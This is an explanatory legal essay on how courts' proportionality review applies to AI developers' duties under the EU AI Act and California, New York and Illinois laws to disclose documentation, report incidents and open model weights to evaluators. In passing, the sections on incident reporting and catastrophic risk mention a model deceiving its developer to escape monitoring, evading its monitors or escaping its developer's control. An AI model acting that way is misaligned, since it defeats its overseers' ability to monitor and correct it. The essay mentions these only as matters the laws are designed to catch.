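# Proportionality Review of Disclosure and Access Duties on AI Developers

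## What AI developers can be made to disclose or open

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places use proportionality review to decide whether the state has good enough reason to limit a right. The court asks, in stages, whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether it can contribute to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well, and whether the gain outweighs the harm to the right. Any limit on a protected right counts as an interference, even if it is justified. Judges have applied the test to police surveillance, laws that made phone companies store their customers' records, and tax authorities' demands for business files.

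Governments now make comparable demands of AI developers. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Companies have rights, as individuals do, so a developer can ask a court to review a duty it objects to.

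### Models, weights and interfaces

To train an AI model, a developer feeds a program enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and the program adjusts a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until its output becomes useful. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs. The weights of a finished model are stored as a set of files. Someone who copies the files can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with weapons.

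Most customers never hold the weights. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can log this traffic and cut users off. A tester with API access can learn a good deal about how a model behaves, but much less about why it behaves that way or how it would behave without the developer's filters. To find that out, the tester may need the weights or the source code, the instructions that programmers (and increasingly AI tools) write to train, run and monitor the model.

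"Developer" here means the company that builds a model and places it on the market. EU law uses the word "provider". That term also covers a company that has someone else develop the model and sells it under its own name, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. A general-purpose AI model, such as the kind behind chatbots, is one that can competently do many different tasks.

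The American state laws cover a narrower group of developers. In California and New York, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025), cites a forecast of around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It also notes that the EU's computing threshold is ten times lower.

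### Five demands and three audiences

The duties differ in what the developer must hand over and to whom. The lightest duty is to publish a summary. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level description of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) lists these and other required points.

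Article 53 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, and to provide this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. It also requires the provider to give information to companies that build products on the model and to publish a summary of the training content, with a different level of detail for each audience.

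Developers can be required to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. SB 53 makes them report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty, with a shorter deadline, from 1 January 2027. Such incidents include theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

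Article 55 of the AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with "systemic risk" (those capable enough to do damage across the EU) to test their models themselves and document these evaluations. They must include adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The most far-reaching duty is to give outsiders access to the model itself. Article 92, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model. It also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so and to request access to the model through an API or to its source code. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that these requests can cover the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

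Illinois became the first US state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the statute, rather than testing the model. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor gets access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

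| What the developer hands over | To the public | To a regulator | To outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Training data (AB 2013, AI Act); safety framework and risk assessments (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Risks from the developer's internal use of its models (SB 53, RAISE Act) | None |
| Documents | None | Technical documentation on request (AI Act) | Materials for the yearly audit (Illinois) |
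| Incident report | None | AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | None |
| Evaluation | Summary of results (SB 53, RAISE Act) | AI Office tests (AI Act) | Tests by experts whom the Commission appoints (AI Act) |
| Hands-on access | None | API, source code, weights (AI Act) | Same access, under a duty of confidentiality (AI Act) |

These laws limit more sensitive material to smaller audiences. None of them forces a developer to release its weights to everyone. Some developers choose to, and the AI Act then relieves them of certain documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Incident reports stay with officials. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) reported that state lawmakers and the governor will see them, possibly with redactions. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also send lawmakers a yearly report of anonymised,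 aggregated incident information.

A developer cannot make a published fact secret again, but it can still protect a fact it has reported to an authority in confidence, as long as the authority keeps its files secure. A developer challenging a publication duty in court can therefore argue that a confidential report would have been enough.

Lawmakers have also built exceptions into the duties to publish. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Lawyers call such limits safeguards, meaning rules on who gets information, for what purpose, for how long and under whose supervision. A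 safeguard makes a duty easier to defend, but a generous one can also defeat its purpose. CalMatters described trade-secret claims as a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models.

### What each side stands to lose

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI developer's trade secrets can include its mix of training data, its training method and the results of failed experiments, all of which would save a competitor time and money. Even a short public summary of training data can expose a developer to lawsuits. The European Commission describes the training-data summary as helping parties with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. A copyright holder who learns from the summary that a developer used a certain collection of books is better placed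 to sue.

Security is a separate concern, and probably the larger one when evaluators have hands-on access. Each additional person or system with access to the weights gives thieves another possible way to reach them, and a developer cannot switch off a stolen model. The Commission may also require a provider to disable logging of the evaluators' work, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This prevents the developer from seeing which tests the evaluators run, but it also removes a record that its security staff would normally want. Because the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, a provider could fairly argue that one part of the law makes another harder to obey. To address the security risk, the regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and the expert must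 maintain those arrangements throughout the appointment.

Developers also pay staff to write the reports and lawyers to check them, and in New York large developers will share the cost of the office that supervises them. Penalties vary widely. California can recover at most $1 million per violation, and New York at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so a European duty burdens a large developer more than a similarly worded American one.

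Developers also lose some control over what they say. A large developer in California must publish summaries of its assessments of "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Few companies would choose to discuss their products in those terms. xAI sued California even over the milder AB 2013, claiming that the law was unconstitutional.

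On the other hand, some dangers are visible only to the developer. Anyone can buy API access to a released model and test it, but that doesn't let them examine a model that the company still uses only internally, or learn that it tried to get around its monitors during development. This is why California and New York call for summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default.

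Much of the legal argument depends on whether developers would tell the public enough without compulsion. The California Legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough, and it concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. It gave no figures and named no company. A court that reviews the finding closely would probably want more evidence, while a deferential court might accept it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports compulsion up to a point. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

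Secrecy sometimes serves the public too. When California exempted incident reports from records requests, its legislature explained that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A full account of how someone got a model to help with a pathogen would be useful to the next person who wanted to try. The public therefore has an interest in someone competent and independent knowing about the danger, which does not always require public disclosure.

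### Where courts apply proportionality review

In the European Union, proportionality is a binding constitutional requirement. Article 52 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights only if they are necessary and proportionate, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can strike down EU legislation or annul a Commission decision that fails this test. The Charter also binds national authorities when they carry out EU law. Every AI Act duty in the table is subject to the proportionality test. The Commission evidently expects proportionality to be questioned, since its regulation on model access cites "proportionality" as a reason for requiring each access decision to specify the technical means, the components and the conditions.

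The European Convention on Human Rights is separate from EU law and binds 46 states, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey. Several of its articles permit interference with a right only if it is "necessary in a democratic society", and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets that phrase to require proportionality. The court cannot annul a national law, but it can find that a state has violated the Convention, and the state must then comply with the judgment.

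Germany did more than any other country to shape the modern test. Its Federal Constitutional Court derives proportionality from the rule of law and from basic rights, and it can void a statute that fails the test. British courts apply the test mainly through the Human Rights Act 1998, which brought rights from the European Convention on Human Rights into domestic law. They can quash a regulator's disproportionate decision, but they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention and leave the remedy to Parliament. Canadian courts work from section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which requires the state to show that a limit on a right is reasonable and demonstrably justified. The Supreme Court of Canada built a staged test on those words in *R. v. Oakes* in 1986.

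The United States has no general proportionality test. American courts apply strict, intermediate or deferential scrutiny, depending on the kind of right and the kind of measure. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that a law compelling a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, and that the level of scrutiny can decide whether courts uphold the law. The duties in California, New York and Illinois are subject to these tests.

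Many developers are subject to both EU and US law. The AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the Act with the July 2026 amendments, still includes this rule. Stan names OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, among those in scope. Either company could argue before a court in Luxembourg that a duty to describe its training data is disproportionate, and before a court in San Francisco that a similar duty is compelled speech.

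## The stages of proportionality review

When a developer challenges a duty as disproportionate before the EU courts in Luxembourg, the judges apply a fixed series of tests. They first ask whether the duty has a basis in law, leaves the core of the affected right intact and pursues a legitimate aim. They then assess suitability, necessity and balancing in the strict sense. The duty must pass every test, so the judges can stop at the first one it fails.

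### From Bavarian pharmacies to the EU Charter

German judges worked out most of these stages. In the nineteenth century, Prussian administrative courts used an early version to stop the police from taking harsher measures than the danger called for. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the idea to a statute, a Bavarian law that allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and it would not seriously hurt the business of pharmacies nearby. Officials had refused a pharmacist a license to open a shop in Traunreut, and he complained that the law violated his right to choose his occupation. Defenders of the law feared that competition among too many pharmacies would make them careless and lead them to sell medicines too freely. The court agreed that public health could justify limits on the trade, but found that Bavaria could protect public health by regulating how companies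 made and sold medicines, without keeping qualified pharmacists out.

In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada set out a method for deciding whether the state has justified a limit on a right under section 1 of the Canadian Charter. Section 1, in force since 1982, contains no such method. Prosecutors had charged David Oakes with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking, and he faced up to life in prison. Once they had proved possession, the Narcotic Control Act required the court to presume that he meant to traffic unless he proved otherwise. Chief Justice Dickson held that this rule violated the presumption of innocence. To decide whether Canada could justify the violation, he asked whether the objective was important enough and whether the means were proportionate to it. He divided the second question into three parts, which Canadian lawyers call rational connection,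 minimal impairment and final balancing. They correspond to suitability, necessity and balancing in the strict sense.

British judges now use nearly the same list. In 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in the British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court found the order disproportionate by five votes to four. Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, and Lord Reed, who dissented, reached opposite conclusions after asking much the same four questions: whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would have done, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance.

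Article 52(1) of the EU Charter, binding since December 2009, sets out all the requirements in two sentences. A limit on a right must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. Subject to the principle of proportionality, it must also be necessary and genuinely serve either an objective of general interest that the EU recognises or the need to protect the rights and freedoms of others. In *The Strict Necessity Test on Data Protection by the CJEU*, Meškić and Samardžić (2017) find it astonishing that the Court of Justice did not work through the established stages in its rulings on stored phone records and relied almost entirely on necessity. A developer therefore cannot count on the Court to address each stage separately.

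Jackson (2015) wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* that constitutional courts and international tribunals around the world now accept proportionality as a general principle of law. She notes that even American courts sometimes use it, for example to review criminal sentences.

### Who has to prove what

Before the stages of review begin, the challenger has to show that the measure limits a right. The state then has to show that the limit is more probably justified than not. In *R. v. Oakes*, Dickson placed this burden on the state because the Charter guarantees the rights and treats limits as exceptions, so whoever relies on an exception has to justify it. He rejected the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt because nobody could prove concepts like "reasonableness" to that degree.

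He still did not mean the lower standard to be easy. The evidence should be "cogent and persuasive" and should make clear the consequences of imposing the limit and of not imposing it. The judges also need to know which alternatives were available to the lawmakers. Some points are so obvious that the state need not prove them.

A lawmaker who regulates AI models will often lack the evidence Dickson had in mind, because some of the harms are rare or have not happened yet. Canadian courts have faced this problem with other subjects. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law, they expect scientific or social science evidence where it exists. Where it is inconclusive, or where nobody could produce it, reason and logic may be enough. For a very slight limit on a right, the state may not need such studies at all. British judges use sterner language. The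 UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes Lord Sumption calling for "an exacting analysis" of the evidence behind the measure. How far judges defer to the lawmaker's reading of the evidence depends on the right and on the subject.

### Basis in law, essence and aim

The requirement of a basis in law stops officials from limiting rights on their own initiative. In Canada the limit can come from a statute, a regulation, judge-made law or a binding general policy that the public body had authority to adopt. People must be able to find the rule and work out what it requires of them. Courts seldom strike down a rule for vagueness, and in *Oakes* nobody disputed that the presumption had a basis in law, since Parliament had enacted it. A limit is more likely to fail because an official went beyond the text. If a statute let an authority ask a developer for documents and the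 authority demanded the model weights, the demand would fail at this stage, however good the reasons for it.

Meškić and Samardžić report that lawyers have no common understanding of what the essence of a right contains or where it ends, and that they disagree about whether the state could ever justify interfering with it. If it could not, a measure that reaches the essence fails whatever its benefits. The Court of Justice has seldom rejected a measure on this ground. The best-known case in which it did, from 2015, concerned laws that gave public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications.

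A developer invoking its trade secrets would have trouble making this argument against a confidential report to an authority. A law requiring developers to publish their weights and training methods in full would be more vulnerable to it, because very little of the right would be left to balance.

At the next stage the state has to name its aim and show that it is important enough to justify limiting a right. In *Oakes* the aim had to address a "pressing and substantial" concern. The prosecution named the fight against drug trafficking, and Dickson thought its importance largely self-evident. He noted that trafficking had caused considerable concern since the 1950s and that Canada had joined international drug treaties.

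Few measures fail because their aim is unimportant, but the aim the state gives at this stage binds it later. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the aim must be specific, must not simply describe the means, must be the real one, and must be the one lawmakers had when they adopted the measure. Courts have not traditionally accepted saving money or administrative convenience alone as a sufficient aim. Canada's Supreme Court applied the rule about timing in 1985, when it refused to treat a statute that enforced the Christian Sabbath as a law about a secular day of rest. A legislature that required summaries of training data for the benefit of copyright holders might therefore struggle to defend the duty later as a way of preventing catastrophes.

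In *Bank Mellat*, too, the Treasury's case in court differed from the reasons ministers had given Parliament, and was in some respects inconsistent with them. The majority counted this against the order, but the minority did not think it decisive.

### Suitability

At the suitability stage, a measure must be able to contribute to its aim, but it need not achieve the aim fully or alone. Canada's Supreme Court has called this requirement "not particularly onerous". The state must show that it is reasonable to suppose the limit may further the aim, and only some applications of the law need to do so. Where scientists can measure the link, the court expects scientific evidence of it.

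Oakes nevertheless won at this stage. The presumption in the Narcotic Control Act covered anyone who possessed a narcotic, in any amount. Dickson reasoned that possessing a very small quantity does not show an intention to sell, so inferring one would be irrational, and a person could go to prison for life because of that inference. He therefore did not consider necessity.

Canadian courts now accept a legal presumption as rationally connected to its aim if it is a logical way to pursue that aim, and they examine at a later stage whether the presumed fact follows from the proved one. The presumption against Oakes would probably pass the suitability stage today and fail at a later one.

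A measure can also fail because the state applies it arbitrarily. The trial judge in *Bank Mellat* had found that any bank doing international business risked serving clients who worked on Iran's weapons. The majority concluded that Bank Mellat posed no greater risk than comparable banks, and that the Treasury had not explained why it had singled it out. Lord Sumption, whom Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* quotes, called the order "irrational in its incidence". The four dissenters gave the Treasury more latitude. They saw good reasons for leaving the other Iranian banks alone and did not think the choice arbitrary.

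An AI developer could use the majority's reasoning if a regulator demanded access to its model but not to a rival's equally capable one. That reasoning would help it less against a statutory threshold. A law that covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power will always include some models that are no more dangerous than others just below the threshold, but it at least applies the same criterion to everyone.

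### Necessity

At the necessity stage, the court asks whether another measure would limit the right less and achieve the aim equally well. A less restrictive measure almost always exists, since the state could nearly always ask for less or do nothing, so almost no limit on a right would survive if a challenger only had to name one. Because the alternative must also be equally effective, the parties argue about how well it would work, and that argument decides many cases.

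In the pharmacy case, the German court found that supervising the medicine trade would protect patients just as well as capping the number of pharmacies. A Canadian case from 2009, *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*, had the opposite outcome. Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence and kept the pictures in a database to stop anyone from obtaining a second licence under another name. Members of the Hutterian Brethren, a Christian farming community, object on religious grounds to being photographed. They proposed a licence without a photograph, which would clearly have interfered less with their religion. Four of the seven judges upheld the requirement, reasoning that leaving people out of the database would weaken the protection against identity theft. Justice Abella, dissenting, replied that hundreds of thousands of Albertans had no licence and so were not in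 the database anyway.

The outcome depends on how literally judges read the requirement that an alternative be equally effective. If they read it literally, the state wins nearly every time, because a milder measure usually achieves at least slightly less. Courts have therefore relaxed the requirement. The Department of Justice Canada explains that an alternative need not satisfy the objective to exactly the same degree as the measure the government chose. The government has to show that no milder means would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed asked whether a milder measure would unacceptably compromise the objective. Lord Sumption asked whether it could *sufficiently* achieve it, and thought that the financial sanctions and risk warnings the Treasury considered enough for comparable banks would have been enough for Bank Mellat.

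Under these formulas, a challenger can win even if the alternative works a little less well. The judge must then decide how much loss the public should accept for the sake of the right, which is a question of weighing.

The outcome also depends heavily on how the state defines its aim. A developer might argue that it could report its training data in confidence instead of publishing a summary. That argument works if the aim is to let the authorities check what the developer used, but it fails under the aim the European Commission gives, because copyright holders cannot act on a report they never see. Courts reject an aim that merely describes the means, because a legislature could otherwise declare that its aim was to have developers publish summaries, and nothing short of publication could achieve that.

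The milder alternative a challenger proposes is often the same measure with tighter safeguards, so the challenger has fewer alternatives to propose if lawmakers have already built strict safeguards into the duty. In the EU, the duty of confidentiality on the Commission's experts has this effect. California's and New York's laws let developers redact trade secrets, which would have the same effect if a court applying proportionality reviewed those laws.

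Although the challenger usually suggests the alternatives, the government should bring evidence of why it did not choose a less intrusive measure that would have been equally effective. In Canada, it helps if the government consulted the people affected, because that suggests it considered a range of options. Judges may also look at what other countries do. A developer challenging a European duty could cite a lighter American one to argue that the lighter duty is enough. The Commission would reply that the American laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work, which will be a strong argument for the next few years.

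Canadian case law suggests that necessity is often the decisive stage. Suitability is easy to pass, and the Department of Justice Canada knows of only one law that failed at final balancing after passing the earlier stages. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, observed in 2007 that the German court relies on final balancing far more than the Canadian one does. Necessity matters even more than usual in EU privacy cases, because the Court of Justice accepts a limit on privacy only so far as it is "strictly necessary", a phrase the European Court of Human Rights had used about secret surveillance in 1978.

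### Balancing in the strict sense

A measure can be suitable and necessary and still be intolerable. If only a life sentence would stop people from throwing cigar stubs into the street, that sentence would pass the necessity stage. The court then has to ask whether the gain to the aim outweighs the harm to the right. Dickson kept this stage because even a rational and minimally intrusive measure for an important aim may hurt individuals or groups too severely. The more severe the harm, the more important the aim must be.

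The only Canadian law to fail at this stage did so in *R. v. K.R.J.* in 2016. Parliament had given judges a new power to forbid people convicted of sexual offences against children any contact with anyone under 16, including people who had offended before the law existed. The Supreme Court accepted the law's aim, its connection to that aim and the lack of a milder way to cover past offenders. But the government could not show that covering them would add much protection, and the harm to fairness was high. In the same judgment, the court allowed a retrospective ban on internet use because technology had changed the danger and the old law had not kept up.

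Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, has given the best-known account of how a court can do this weighing methodically. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He turns this into a fraction, the weight formula. He puts the right on top, but the formula is easier to follow with the aim there:

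W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

Quantities numbered 1 concern the aim, and those numbered 2 concern the right. I₂ is the seriousness of the interference with the right, and I₁ is the seriousness of the harm to the aim if the state did not interfere. W₁ and W₂ are the abstract importance of the two interests. Life, for instance, ranks above the general freedom to do as one likes. Where the interests rank equally, W₁ and W₂ cancel out. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the evidence on each side.

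Alexy grades seriousness as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and evidence as reliable (1), plausible (1/2) or not evidently false (1/4). If W is above 1, the aim prevails and the measure stands. If W is below 1, the measure fails. If W is exactly 1, the two sides are equal and the lawmaker may choose.

Alexy's main example is a German judgment on health warnings. Tobacco companies argued that a duty to print the warnings on their packets violated their freedom to pursue their trade. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the duty a light interference, and the health risks of smoking are serious. With equal abstract weights and reliable evidence on both sides, the formula gives (4 × 1 × 1) / (1 × 1 × 1) = 4, so the warnings are clearly justified. The court called the outcome obvious. Alexy contrasts the warnings with a total ban on tobacco products, which he would rate as a serious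 interference.

The table varies the example. The right-hand side of the fraction depends only on the measure, because nobody doubts that both measures limit the companies' freedom.

| Measure | Evidence that the measure protects health | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Reliable | (4 × 1) / 1 | 4, stands |
| Warnings | Plausible | (4 × 1/2) / 1 | 2, stands |
| Warnings | Not evidently false | (4 × 1/4) / 1 | 1, lawmaker decides |
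| Total ban | Reliable | (4 × 1) / 4 | 1, lawmaker decides |
| Total ban | Plausible | (4 × 1/2) / 4 | 1/2, fails |
| Total ban | Not evidently false | (4 × 1/4) / 4 | 1/4, fails |

Even if the evidence has a reliability of only 1/4, the two sides weigh the same, and the legislature may still require the warnings. The ban fails on the same evidence because it needs reliable evidence just to reach a tie. Alexy separately states the principle that the more heavily an interference weighs, the more certain its factual premises must be.

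The formula can also be used to infer from a judgment how serious an interference could have been, as Alexy shows with the court's decision on cannabis. The judges upheld the criminal prohibition although they thought the legislature's factual assumptions uncertain and only "maintainable", which puts R₁ at 1/2. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the numerator cannot exceed 4 × 1/2 = 2. The prohibition could therefore be upheld only if the interference with liberty was no more than moderate.

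The same limit would apply to a law against catastrophic AI risk. Almost everyone would call the harm serious. If a court found the evidence for it only plausible, the state could interfere lightly or moderately with developers' rights, but not seriously. If the court found the evidence merely not evidently false, the state could interfere only lightly. On this account, the outcome of a dispute over a duty to hand over a model's weights would depend on how seriously the duty interferes with the developer's rights and how strong the evidence of danger is.

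### The dispute over balancing

Many philosophers and lawyers doubt that judges can weigh competing interests rationally. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that no rational standards exist for it, so that "weighing takes place either arbitrarily or unreflectively". The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink thought that balancing comes down to subjective decisions. Alexy quotes both and accepts that they would be right if judges could not make rational judgements about how serious an interference is and how much the opposing interest matters. He uses a case about an insult to argue that judges can.

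*Titanic*, a German satirical magazine, called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression, because it might discourage the magazine from working as it had before. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke in which the magazine gave many people mock birth names (the federal president was a "born Citizen"), so the court rated the harm to the officer as moderate at most. On Alexy's scale, moderate harm (2) against serious interference (4) gives 2/4, and the magazine did not have to pay for the phrase. "Cripple" humiliated a severely disabled man, and the court rated that harm as serious. Since the harm and the interference were equally serious, the court let the award for that word stand.

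Alexy answers the objection that money and an insult have too little in common to compare by arguing that the court compares only how much each matters under the constitution. People can disagree about that, but they are arguing about the correct reading of a single document, which gives them a common point of view. That common point of view and a rough scale make the comparison possible. He adds that the judges in *Titanic* gave reasons for their grades, which anyone can examine and dispute, so the grades were neither arbitrary nor unreflective.

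This reply works well for the insult "cripple", where few people would dispute the grade. It is weaker for "born Murderer", because Alexy admits that one could argue about whether the harm there was only moderate. If the judges had rated it serious, the magazine would have had to pay.

Other critics mainly complain, according to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, that balancing gives rights either too little force or too much. Habermas made the first complaint. He thought a right no longer works as a barrier once a court may weigh it against any sufficiently large public benefit. Alexy replies that a right's resistance grows faster than the interference does. Humiliation as deep as the officer's reaches a person's dignity, and hardly any reason could justify it. Alexy represents this by doubling the values from one grade to the next. On a finer scale of nine grades, the life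 sentence for the cigar stub is an interference worth 256, set against an aim worth 1. If he had numbered the grades from one to nine and subtracted, the gap would have been only 8.

Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, attacked proportionality review in his 2009 article *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* He argued that balancing presents moral questions as questions of measurement. In his view, when judges ask how intensive or far-reaching an interference is, they stop asking whether the state has treated someone wrongly. He thought the language of weight hides the moral judgement that decides the case and lets in interests that should never count against a right.

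In his 2012 book *Proportionality*, Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, proposes social importance as a common scale. He argues that judges should compare the social importance of a measure's extra benefit with the social importance of preventing its extra harm to the right. They then have to decide only whether what the warnings add to public health matters more than what they take from the tobacco companies, not whether public health matters more than free trade. Barak's test gives no method for assessing social importance, though, so Tsakyrakis could say that judges still have to make the moral judgement at a different point.

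Mattias Kumm, a German constitutional scholar, defends a more modest view of the test. He sees it as a checklist that requires the state to justify itself to the people it burdens, with room for moral argument at every stage. A court can exclude a bad reason when it examines the aim, before any weighing. On this reading, the test does not replace moral judgement, and Tsakyrakis's objection applies to judges who use it mechanically.

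The numbers can mislead, because the result may depend on how many grades the scale has. A duty might interfere seriously, but only just seriously, with a developer's rights in order to avert an exceptionally grave harm, on plausible evidence. On the three-grade scale both the interference and the harm count as serious, so the result is (4 × 1/2) / 4 = 1/2, and the duty fails. On the nine-grade scale the interference is worth 64 and the harm 256, so the result is (256 × 1/2) / 64 = 2, and the duty stands. A government that defends a heavy duty by pointing to catastrophic risk should therefore prefer the finer scale, and the developer should prefer the cruder one.

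Alexy himself states that the numbers only illustrate the structure of the argument, that courts can often barely tell light from serious, and that his formula does nothing to justify the values that go into it. Those values need their own reasons, which *Brute balancing, proportionality and meta-weighing of reasons* proposes to supply by asking which features of a case make a reason count and which make it stronger or weaker.

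## The rights companies can invoke and how strictly courts review

Alexy's formula requires grading how seriously a measure interferes with a right, so a developer must first choose which right to plead. The EU Charter offers companies several. The right that applies to almost any duty gives little protection, and the rights with stronger protection cover only part of what a regulator would ask for.

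### Business freedom and property

Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business, which includes a company's freedom to use its money, staff and technology as it sees fit. The General Court of the European Union, in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), held that a measure interferes with this freedom if it requires a company to take steps that may be expensive, considerably affect how it organises its work, or require difficult technical solutions. Amazon had challenged the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law that imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, pay for an independent audit, open some of their data to researchers and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. The court readily found an interference. The AI Act's duties to evaluate models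 and open them to the Commission are similar enough that a developer should also be able to establish an interference easily.

Showing that the interference is unjustified is much harder. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices", a qualification that most Charter rights lack. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, relied on that wording in *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky had bought the exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law required it to let ORF, the public broadcaster, use short extracts in news programmes, and limited ORF's payment to the extra cost of providing the signal, which was zero. The Court upheld the rule and ranked the public's access to information above Sky's contractual freedom.

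Sky also claimed that the rule took its property, which Article 17 protects. The IPKat's *The low cost of balancing broadcasting* (2013) quotes the Court's answer that EU law already provided for short news reports when Sky signed its contract in August 2009, so Sky had never acquired the unrestricted right it claimed. A developer could get a similar answer if it trained a model after the AI Act's duties took effect and then claimed a right to withhold what the Act requires. That answer would be less convincing if the developer wanted to protect a training method it had worked out years before the duties took effect.

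It is also unclear how far a trade secret counts as property. Article 17 protects intellectual property, but the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets deliberately created no exclusive right to secret information, so a rival that independently discovers the same method may use it, which a patent would prevent. Developers can also invoke confidentiality under Article 7, as Amazon did. Under either article, a developer has a better case against a duty to publish a secret than against a duty to report it confidentially.

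### Premises, correspondence and expression

Article 7 protects private life, the home and communications, and companies can rely on parts of it. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for the home can cover a company's offices. French competition inspectors had raided 56 companies in 1985 without a judge's permission and taken several thousand documents. The court found a violation partly because the inspectors had not needed a warrant. Companies still get less protection than individuals.

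In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could inspect the German railway company's offices without a warrant, because judges could review the inspection afterwards. It nevertheless annulled two of the three inspection decisions because the Commission had briefed its inspectors on a separate suspicion that the first decision did not mention, and they had left with documents about it.

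The same approach now applies to email. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026), Portugal's competition authority had seized employees' emails from several companies with a warrant from prosecutors rather than a court. The Court held that business emails are "communications" under Article 7 of the Charter, whatever their content. It then applied Article 52(1) and found that the seizures had a basis in Portuguese law and respected the essence of the right, since the authority got no general access to personal data and could use what it found only to identify anticompetitive conduct. The seizures also served fair competition, and no milder means would have worked as well. The Court therefore did not require prior approval by a judge, provided that the law set strict limits on the authority and gave those affected an effective review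 afterwards.

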